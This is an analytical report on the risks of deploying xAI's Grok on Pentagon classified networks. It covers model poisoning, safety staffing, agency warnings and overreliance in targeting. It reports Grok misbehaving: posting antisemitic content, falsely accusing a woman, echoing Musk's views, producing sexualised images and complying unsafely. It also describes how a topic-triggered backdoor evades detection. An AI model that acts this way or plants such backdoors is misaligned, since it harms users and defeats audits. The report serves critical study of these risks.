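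*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested other searches on about 800 poisoned models with up to 70 billion parameters. The most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 tests. That is a fairly good result for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the training data, but the researchers had added the trigger to the candidates and knew what bad behaviour to look for. Three other, more sophisticated methods never found the trigger.

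The search also produced false alarms. In one model, 97% of the random tokens set off the behaviour, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues still regard such a model as suspicious, and a buyer could reasonably reject it without knowing why so many tokens set off the behaviour. They also found that some poisoned models' scores on a standard test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10%, while their scores on other tests barely changed.

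In their stealthiest attack, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and to behave normally otherwise. The attack worked in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Trying strange phrases on the model would not reveal this backdoor, because its trigger is an ordinary subject. To find it, someone would have to suspect that the model was biased about Musk and ask it about him.

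## xAI's safety staff and record

A hidden bias about Elon Musk is easy to miss unless someone at the vendor thinks to look for it. The op-ed criticized xAI for having few people to look for such biases. This criticism is the only one of the op-ed's three claims specific to Grok, and reporting from early 2026 largely supports it.

### How small was the team?

The most specific figure comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in February 2026. Two people told the reporters that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. "Dozens" is imprecise, but the reporters were comparing teams with similar duties.

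Wayt reported in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk’s Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* that X, Musk's social network, had laid off half of an engineering team that fought spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. The team had fewer than 20 people before the cut and more than 100 before Musk bought the company in 2022. Those engineers policed a social network, so the size of their team is weak evidence of how many people were testing Grok.

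There is no good count for January 2026, but the team had probably shrunk. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN report by Gold from that month, named three people who had just announced they were leaving. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, Norman Mu led safety work on the later stages of training and on reasoning, and Alex Chen led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Their departures don't show that the team of "two or three" fell to zero, because the Post seems to treat the senior leaders as a separate small group.

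More people left in February, including Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led research and safety, according to Nolan (2026) in *X-odus*. Musk said some of the departures that winter were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". But a former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* noted that the new organisation chart Musk shared on X didn't mention a safety team.

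Musk's reply, which gave MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) its title, is partly right. The engineers who build a feature often know best how it could go wrong, and other staff can easily ignore a separate safety team. But if safety is everyone's job, an outsider who finds a fault may not know whom to contact. Siddiqui and colleagues found that even X's safety staff, who worked for the same owner, had trouble working out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

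Most of these accounts come from anonymous people, some of whom had left the company and may have had grievances. One former employee has made similar complaints under his own name. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. His allegations are consistent with the other accounts. xAI has done little to rebut these claims in the press. It sent CNN an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies" and did not answer a detailed request for comment from the Post.

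xAI's safety staffing since then is less clear. After the scandal over sexualised images, xAI advertised several new safety jobs. SpaceX merged with xAI in February, and a month later Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By the summer, someone was running the jailbreak tests that xAI published for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, so the claim of "zero safety" was no longer literally true, if it ever had been. But xAI does not appear to have said how many safety staff it has, and the introduction of the Starshield AI name in August doesn't show whether the military product has its own.

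The merger with SpaceX may have helped by bringing in people who know how to handle classified work but wouldn't be included in a count of AI safety staff. SpaceX already had such people because it has launched military and intelligence satellites for years, but it is unclear whether any of them work on Grok.

### Three jobs called "safety"

"Safety" at an AI company can mean at least three kinds of work, and some matter much more to a classified network than others.

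| Job | Typical work | A failure on SIPRNet or JWICS |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harmful outputs | Training the model to refuse, labelling bad answers, catching abusive users | An offensive or biased answer, which is usually an embarrassment |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Checking whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer | An agent that can do more damage than its administrators expected |
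| Protecting systems and data | Guarding the model's files, its updates and users' conversations | A tampered update, or secrets shown to the wrong people |

The published staff figures barely cover the work that matters most on a classified network, which is protecting systems and data. The team of two or three was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. The three people who left in December worked on the product and on the model's behaviour. xAI's job advertisement for a *Manager, Safety Operations* describes someone who handles appeals, oversees labelling and looks for new kinds of abuse. None of this indicates how many engineers protect xAI's servers.

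Resistance to prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into the table. Developers build much of it in during training, as they do refusals, but on a military network it serves to protect data and keep summaries accurate. At xAI this work probably fell to the small group that was losing people. Although most of a safety team's work has little to do with espionage, the staffing claim is therefore most relevant to the Pentagon when applied to prompt injection.

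The instructions xAI gave the staff who shaped Grok's behaviour mattered far more than the number of staff. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that xAI had hundreds of "AI tutors" who labelled Grok's outputs to improve them. xAI originally advised staff to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that policy, and some staff were labelling AI-made nudes or training the model on explicit conversations.

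Testing a model for dangerous abilities can be partly automated. Two people can run a standard set of questions about chemical weapons overnight, but they will struggle to invent good new tests or interpret a strange result. Protecting systems depends as much on the staff's authority as on their number, because one engineer who can stop a release protects them better than ten who can only write memos about it.

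### Antisemitic posts, exposed chats and sexualised images

xAI's public record is better evidence than its staffing, because it includes what actually went wrong. Not all of it is relevant to the military.

Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed the standing instructions for the version of Grok that replies to users on X. The new instructions included a direction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Musk announced on the Friday that Grok had improved significantly. By Tuesday it was calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an account as hers, and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the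 Texas floods.

xAI apologised and blamed a "code path update", a change in the software around the model, as FedScoop reported. Days later it had to explain two further problems with its new model, Grok 4. When people asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, found the viral jokes about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. When they asked what it thought about something, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying it had adjusted the instructions and published the details.

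The offensive posts are mainly a problem for public use. A classified copy of Grok can have different instructions, and an analyst who got an answer praising Hitler would know something had gone wrong. But the cause of the posts is relevant to classified use, because a short change to the instructions altered Grok's behaviour on subjects it wasn't meant to affect, and xAI's checks didn't stop the change from going live. The Pentagon could make the same mistake when it writes its own instructions.

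The surname problem should worry the military more. Grok found a joke about itself in its search results and treated it as fact, even though no adversary was trying to deceive it. False reports in an intelligence archive would exploit the same weakness. Grok's tendency to look up Musk's opinions would be harmless on a network that contained nothing by Musk, but it could cause problems on GenAI.mil, which has a live feed from X.

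Grok has also exposed users' conversations. Warren cited an August 2025 BBC report that hundreds of thousands of supposedly private Grok chats had turned up in Google results. That can't happen on SIPRNet, because Google can't reach it, and chats on GenAI.mil sit in an environment that the Pentagon has approved for sensitive data. Still, this incident and the chat-leaking flaw that xAI left open for at least two months are among the few public clues to how well the company protects users' data, and both reflect poorly on it.

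The largest scandal began in late December 2025, after xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Users could tag Grok under a photo of a real woman and ask it to undress her. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Two governments banned the chatbot, according to Huo's *Elon Musk's X to block AI chatbot Grok from making explicit images*. X then announced that it would block such edits of real people where they were illegal, but the Post found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app.

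An administrator can leave image editing out of a classified system, so events inside the company are more relevant to military use. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. A source told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the scandal. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that companies can build guardrails against such images, though these slow the model down and sometimes block harmless requests.

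If that account is right, extra staff might not have prevented the scandal, because employees spotted the danger and their managers went ahead anyway. This is a worse sign for the Pentagon than a small team would be. A company can hire more people in a few months, but a customer who reports a flaw also needs someone at the company who is willing to act on it. However, Musk's dislike of restrictions on what Grok may say doesn't imply that he is relaxed about foreign spies. He regards those restrictions as censorship, and nobody has accused him of viewing security measures such as passwords that way.

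### Safety documents and outside tests

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune. Its documents have improved since, and its model cards now show a buyer how often Grok gives in to standard jailbreaks. But they have become less useful on prompt injection, because xAI has stopped reporting those results.

Outside tests have mostly examined whether the public can get dangerous help from a chatbot. FAR.AI's leaderboard, on which Grok 4.5 was so cheap to jailbreak, makes xAI look careless beside OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference looks smaller in a later test by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

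These results are compatible, because a safeguard can be hard to break completely and still fail on some questions. They also weaken one common complaint about Grok. Warren's March letter listed advice on murders and terrorist attacks among Grok's faults, but the Pentagon could not avoid this fault by choosing another of the big four chatbots. The fault also matters much less on JWICS than on the open internet.

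### What the NSA and the GSA warned about

Officials at several agencies had raised different concerns about Grok before the Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to use it in classified settings, according to giga.law's *Federal Agency Officials Warn About Safety for Grok Chatbot*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of 27 February.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, reviewed several language models in November 2024. People familiar with the classified review told The Wall Street Journal that the agency had found security concerns with Grok that other models, such as Claude, did not share. Some parts of the Pentagon avoided Grok as a result. This is the most relevant of the warnings because the NSA was assessing security. It is also the oldest, dating from eight months before Grok 4 came out, and nobody has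 said publicly what the concerns were. They could have been about the model, the company's servers or its ownership.

Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok, partly because its training data was hard to trace and partly because the office thought xAI did too little red teaming. Red teaming means attacking your own product to find its weaknesses before others do. A safety staff of two or three people would be likely to fall behind on that work, although the Journal didn't link the staff's size to the shortage of red teaming.

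In August 2025 FedScoop wrote that the safety team at the General Services Administration (GSA) was still analysing Grok. It also relayed a Wired report in which two sources said they believed GSA had dropped an earlier deal because of Grok's antisemitic posts. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* says that Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's buying arm, then emailed staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH [White House]". The schedule is the list of products that agencies can buy.

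In September 2025, GSA struck a deal to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents. But FedScoop noted at the time that Grok was missing from USAi, GSA's own site for trying out AI models. It was still missing in February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, according to the Journal. GSA officials had recently been told to put xAI's logo on the site. The logo appeared, but the models offered there were from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

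By then a GSA team had sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The Journal quoted its finding that the failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok did as it was told too readily without protective instructions or filters. SplxAI had found much the same when it attacked Grok 4 without a system prompt. Wilkins recounted that GSA officials also thought Grok too sycophantic. Government reviewers made the claim about data poisoning.

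A fourth warning came from inside the Pentagon. A team under Matthew Johnson, its chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety and whether it met government ethical standards. Johnson stepped down in mid-February, partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. He didn't confirm this, but referred the Journal to a farewell post that praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations".

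The official answers didn't address the findings. Gruenbaum said that GSA rigorously evaluates models, that it had followed its procedures and that Grok would stay on the schedule. He had passed on the White House's instruction the year before, so his assurance is less convincing than one from someone who had been free to refuse. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, called xAI one of "America's national champion" AI companies and said he looked forward to seeing Grok on GenAI.mil. xAI didn't respond to the Journal.

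Ed Forst, the head of GSA, took the matter to the White House. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then called xAI, according to Particle.news, and the company gave her its assurance about a separate government platform.

Most of this rests on anonymous sources, and rivalry between agencies may have influenced some of it. But the NSA, GSA and two teams at the Pentagon are unlikely to have all reached unfavourable views of the same model by chance. Grok therefore probably had weaknesses its rivals lacked, at least up to early 2026. How serious these were on a network with proper controls is unclear from the warnings.

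Officials did find Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. This may come from the same trait, its tendency to follow instructions without much resistance. Such a model will probably play an enemy more convincingly than one that often refuses, but it will also be easier for a real enemy to use.

### Is the government version different?

xAI's reply to Wiles is the obvious answer to almost everything in this record. The Pentagon isn't installing the chatbot that insulted people on X, so critics who cite its behaviour there may be testing the wrong product.

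There is decent evidence that a separate government version of Grok exists. According to Fields, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, referred under oath in June to the "Grok Gov Model" and said it had "tailored functionality" for planning, writing reports, logistics and studying adversaries. The U.S. Department of War's *Department of War Launches Starshield AI's Grok for Government on GenAI.mil* also gives the product its own name, though that is very weak evidence. Any copy on SIPRNet or JWICS has to run separately from the public one.

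Stanley's statement is weaker evidence that this version works well. In the longer quotation in Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley said that the Maven Smart System, with Grok inside it, "enabled" the strikes on Iran, then praised the efficiency that Grok had added. Grok therefore probably contributed less than shorter accounts of his statement suggest. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reports that the Justice Department used the statement to argue that Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks. The department was making a legal case for keeping a data centre's power on, rather than reporting test results.

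The IL5 rating of Grok for Government also doesn't show that the model is safer, since a model can behave badly on a secure system. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that the rating doesn't establish whether the model is accurate or right for a given task.

A government version of Grok can easily have different standing instructions and filters, no image editing and no live access to X. Those changes would deal with most of the public failures, including the "politically incorrect" instruction and the photos edited to undress people. Separate hosting would deal with the exposure of chats on Google. But if xAI started from the same trained model, the government version probably inherits the public Grok's tendencies, such as treating what it reads as true and following instructions too readily. Tailoring it for military reports would not necessarily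 remove them.

In the court case, the government argued that shutting off power to xAI's data centre near Memphis would harm military operations. A copy of Grok already installed on a closed network would keep running without Memphis, so the government was presumably worried about training new versions there or about services outside the closed networks. Either way, the government version seems to depend on the same machines as the public one, which hints that the two are closely related.

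xAI could settle much of this by running the tests in its model cards on both versions and publishing the results side by side, and it doesn't appear to have done so. Until it does, the difference between the versions could count against Grok as well as for it. The military's unclassified Grok reportedly had its ordinary safeguards lifted, as did ChatGPT and Gemini. If the Pentagon didn't put other protections in their place, that would bring Grok closer to the "unguarded configurations" in which GSA's team had found it least safe.

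## Trusting confident answers that are wrong

The op-ed's third claim is that personnel may trust answers that are confident but wrong. A model can make mistakes even if nobody has tricked it and its maker employs many safety staff. For example, it might misread a table and give Friday as the foreign supply ship's departure date, and an analyst might believe it because nothing in the wording suggests doubt.

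### Overreliance, automation bias and calibration

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output more often than its accuracy justifies. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

Suppose the model's answer is that a supply ship is in dry dock, but the analyst has a satellite photo from that morning showing the dock empty. If she assumes the photo is misdated and accepts the model's answer, she is showing automation bias. A colleague without the photo might pass on the same answer without checking it because he has forty more to get through. He may not especially trust machines, and might treat a tired lieutenant's summary the same way. He is still overrelying on the model, but warning him about trusting machines won't help much, because he needs more time or fewer answers to check.

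Calibration is the match between how confident a system sounds and how often it is right, regardless of what its users do. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers and calls each 80% likely, about 80 will be right.

A model can be accurate without being well calibrated, and vice versa. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives its confidence as 60% on every answer, it is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. A model that is right 95% of the time and always sounds certain is far more useful, but readers can't tell which 5% of its answers are wrong.

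### Why a wrong answer sounds like a right one

A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word fragment is and choosing a likely one. Suppose an analyst asks when two ships entered service. For a famous aircraft carrier, the model may put nearly all the probability on one year. For an obscure tanker, it may put 30% on 1987, 25% on 1988, and the rest on other years. In both cases it will probably write "The ship entered service in" and add the likeliest year. Chat software normally hides the probabilities, so the analyst sees two sentences worded the same way, even though the carrier's date is almost certainly right and the tanker's is probably wrong.

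Showing her the probabilities would help only up to a point, because they measure how likely the words are, and a false statement that thousands of people have repeated online can have a high probability.

Turning a raw model into a chatbot can also worsen its calibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the raw model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but that this match worsened after later training.

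Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame confident wrong answers on the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Developers who want high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

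Their remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a model should answer only when it is at least *t* likely to be right, the deduction for a wrong answer should be:

t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model that is exactly 75% likely to be right therefore averages 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points, and any less certain guess loses points on average. With a threshold of 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points. Someone drafting an award citation might accept the lower threshold, but a planner choosing targets presumably wouldn't. A general-purpose chatbot has no information about which of them it is serving unless somebody provides it.

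Misplaced confidence is a particular problem in intelligence work because American intelligence standards require analysts to state how likely a judgment is and how confident they are in it. A chatbot asked for a summary usually gives one version of events without stating either. If an analyst asks for likelihoods, the chatbot will readily add "highly likely", but she can't assume that the phrase reflects any weighing of the evidence.

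### How often is Grok wrong?

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions that allows models to decline to answer. Grok 4 got about 40% right. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer about 64% of the time and otherwise mostly declined. It gave about 38 wrong answers for every 40 right ones, so when it answered one of these questions, it was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

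Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Grok, but gave a wrong answer in only 48% of the cases where it could have declined. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than either, but gave a wrong answer in 88% of those cases. Grok's rate was between the two, so these results do little to support the idea that it is more likely than its rivals to give a wrong answer instead of declining. The questions were deliberately hard, and all of these models are now old.

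xAI's own figures are more flattering. When it released Grok 4.1 that same month, it reported that factual errors on users' real questions had fallen from about 12% with an earlier model to about 4%. But the test let Grok search the web, which a copy on SIPRNet can't do. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published accuracy or calibration figures for the government version.

The best current models answer easy questions correctly nearly all the time, though less consistently than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

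A little arithmetic makes the drop less surprising. If a model had a 3% chance of error on every try, and each try were independent, it would get five in a row right about 86% of the time:

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

Real errors aren't independent, since a model tends to get the same questions wrong repeatedly. But the calculation shows how an error rate that looks negligible in a demonstration adds up in daily use. An officer may decide to trust the model after it correctly answers a question he knows, but that is weaker evidence than he thinks, because a colleague who words the question slightly differently the next day may get a wrong answer in the same assured tone.

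Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. An office that uses Grok only to edit documents should therefore expect a smaller gap than one that gives it photographs.

### How many errors get past a reviewer?

The Pentagon usually responds to concerns about unreliable AI by saying that a person will check its output. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors let 20 through. If the model's confident wording makes them less careful and they catch only 30%, they let through 35 of the same 50.

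| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 97% | 30 | 30% | 21 |

These numbers are invented, but the last row illustrates a real problem. The better model makes 30 errors instead of 50, but if reviewers come to trust it and catch only 30% of errors instead of 60%, slightly more get through (21 instead of 20). The Pentagon could therefore upgrade Grok and report higher accuracy without reducing the number of errors that get past reviewers.

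Rare errors are hard to catch. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every second answer keeps checking, but one who finds a mistake every few days may stop reading the original documents at all. She can defend this as a sensible use of her time, often rightly, because most of the checks she skips would have found nothing.

### Experiments on misplaced trust

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an initial answer, saw advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

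People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Many people who joined GenAI.mil in its first year are probably in the middle group, because they have used a chatbot enough to be impressed but not enough to see it fail badly. However, the participants in the study were members of the public, and the advice they received was a simple identification, whereas a language model can also supply several paragraphs of reasons.

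Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave more than 500 people a simulated drone mission. Each participant briefly saw images of targets, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian ally, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in well over half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% before the advice to about 50% after it. Some deference was reasonable, because the images were deliberately hard to remember and participants could not look at them again.

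Unlike those two experiments, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) used language models. Participants saw the models' answers to test questions, with explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They consistently overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations further increased their confidence, although the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate.

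That result is a reason to doubt that asking Grok to explain itself will expose its errors. An explanation helps readers who check its steps, but readers in a hurry may take its length as evidence of care.

Professional expertise doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from trusting wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations contained no errors. All 44 had already taken 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output.

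The study is small, and its comparison group also had ChatGPT's help, so part of the gap comes from losing good advice on three cases. But doctors are probably the best available substitute for intelligence analysts, because public experiments that test current language models on serving intelligence staff are hard to find. Like analysts, doctors work with incomplete evidence under time pressure and train for years to doubt the obvious answer.

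*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025), a survey of 319 office workers, suggests how the habit develops at work. Participants reported thinking less critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically when they had more confidence in themselves. They were describing their own thinking, so their reports may be inaccurate. It is also unclear whether confidence affected how critically they thought, because people may reasonably save their effort for tasks that AI does badly.

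Over time, relying on Grok also makes staff officers worse at checking it. Writing a plan teaches an officer what might go wrong and how to respond, and the people best able to check Grok learned this without it. An officer who accepts a model's plan misses that lesson, even if the plan is good, and will be less able to recognise a bad plan next time.

Hidden AI use makes this worse. Burke mentions in Small Wars Journal an Anthropic study that found many employees hide their use of AI at work. A commander who doesn't know that a model wrote an assessment will judge it by the reputation of the officer who signed it. He may also treat agreement among three staff officers as independent confirmation when they all consulted the same model.

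### Grok, Maven and 2,000 targets in Iran

Most of these errors do little harm in office work. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the strongest challenge to the idea that human review will catch the serious ones. In a sworn statement that June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, connected Grok with strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

The average of one target every 2.9 minutes doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams presumably worked at once. Human attention per target depends on how many people were involved, which the Pentagon hasn't disclosed.

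Army exercises give some idea of how far staffing could fall. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

"Efficiency" in this setting largely means less human time per target. If half of each cell is on duty at any time, a cell of 2,000 people could spend 48 working hours on each of 2,000 targets over 96 hours, while a cell of 20 could spend 29 minutes on each. The real number of people working on Iranian targets was surely far higher than 20, so the 29 minutes is not an estimate for the war.

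That may be harmless if the software removes only drudgery. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. By that estimate, the old cell would have spent about 86 minutes of its 48 hours thinking. Even if the new cell gathered no data at all, it would have only a third as much time to think. These are rough figures from different settings, so I would not rely on the exact ratio.

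CSIS says that analysts still review AI's image labels and that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing judgment. It supports the claim about speed with several figures but gives no error rates. Checking a label is also a narrow task. A person can confirm in seconds that a yellow box surrounds a building, but the box doesn't show what the building is used for now.

That distinction may have mattered on the first day of the war, when a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry, and no public evidence links Grok, or any other language model, to the choice of that target. But an outdated record is the kind of error that a language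 model would repeat confidently and a reviewer would miss unless she looked for newer evidence.

### What Stanley's statement was for

Stanley was helping the government to end the NAACP's lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres near Memphis, not reporting on how well Grok had performed. Air Force Times quotes his warning that a shutdown would hinder xAI from improving Grok, which would impair the department's ability to "keep pace with adversaries".

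*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) also argued that the executive branch could end such a lawsuit whatever its motives, and that judges shouldn't review them. The government was therefore asking for a ruling that would have left Stanley's sworn claims about Grok untested.

The court didn't give the government what it wanted. By November, a judge had also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

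It is unclear whether Stanley credited Grok with the strikes. The news agency AFP quotes him as writing that Maven "enabled" them, but the government's lawyers made Grok the subject and put Maven in brackets, and Fields also names Grok. If AFP's version is right, his claim about Grok was much weaker.

The dates raise further doubt. xAI's agreement for classified systems became public on 23 February, five days before the war. Until then, Claude had been the only model on the most sensitive networks. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reported that Claude, used inside Maven, helped generate about 1,000 prioritised targets on the first day. Some months into the war, CSIS still described Anthropic as the company that had powered Maven's language features "to date", and didn't know which other models would be added.

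Air Force Times places the 96 hours at the start of the war. If that is right, Pentagon staff would have had to install Grok in Maven within days of the agreement, while Claude was doing the same work. That is possible, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that adding models to classified systems takes a lot of work. Stanley may have meant a later 96 hours, which would be consistent with the quoted sentence. But it seems most likely that he described what Maven had achieved and let Grok share the credit.

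His statement omits nearly everything that would help readers judge the risk of overreliance. It gives no error rate for Grok and no account of who reviewed its output. Air Force Times notes that he didn't explain how operators used Grok in combat. According to CSIS, language models in Maven can, among other things, answer questions about the battlefield, interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. An error in a suggested course of action could be much more serious than one in a formatted report, but the statement doesn't distinguish between the two.

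Stanley said that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network, which he equated to as many as six million pages. Much of this is presumably text that the models read rather than wrote, and he didn't say how much of it went through Grok. Nobody could read that many pages a day, which is why people use a model and also why human review can cover only a small part of its work.

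### How officials and critics read the strikes

Officials treat speed as the achievement. O'Connor quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, as saying that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". An expert told Fortune (2026) in the war's first week that strikes of such speed and volume would have been almost impossible without AI. That is probably true, but it is evidence only about speed, and nobody has published figures that would show whether the decisions were smarter.

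Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small" and that "mistakes will be made". He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war went on. Commanders can also rely too much on a system even when its answers are all correct, if they ask it the wrong question.

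Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The White House called all of them legitimate, while critics blamed overreliance on AI for mistaken strikes and civilian deaths. At this scale, small differences in review matter. If 1% of 13,000 proposed targets were mistaken, reviewers who caught 60% of the 130 mistakes would let 52 through, and reviewers who caught 30% would let 91 through. These rates are hypothetical, and the true ones could be far lower or higher.

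Some criticism went beyond the evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, wrote that the government had used "a consumer AI product" to bomb a country. But Stanley was describing a government version inside a military platform, and as eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out, the filing didn't describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently. Stanciuc had a stronger basis for objecting that the public learned of Grok's role only because of a dispute about air pollution. The NAACP's lawyers rejected the security argument altogether. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice called it "a desperate attempt to protect wealthy corporations".

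Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that type of error. He thinks whether anyone checks the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

### When people distrust a good tool

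Ignoring a correct answer can also kill people. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew told the captain it was descending. Stress and misreading probably explain this error better than a dislike of computers, but a crew that had given more weight to the display might not have fired.

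Fifteen years later, a US Patriot missile crew in Iraq made the opposite mistake. The system classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and the crew trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the Patriot as a case study. A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not have prevented both accidents.

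Experts also reject good advice from language models. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 doctors diagnose written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 could evidently have done much better by accepting more of its answers, although tidy written cases suit a model better than real patients do.

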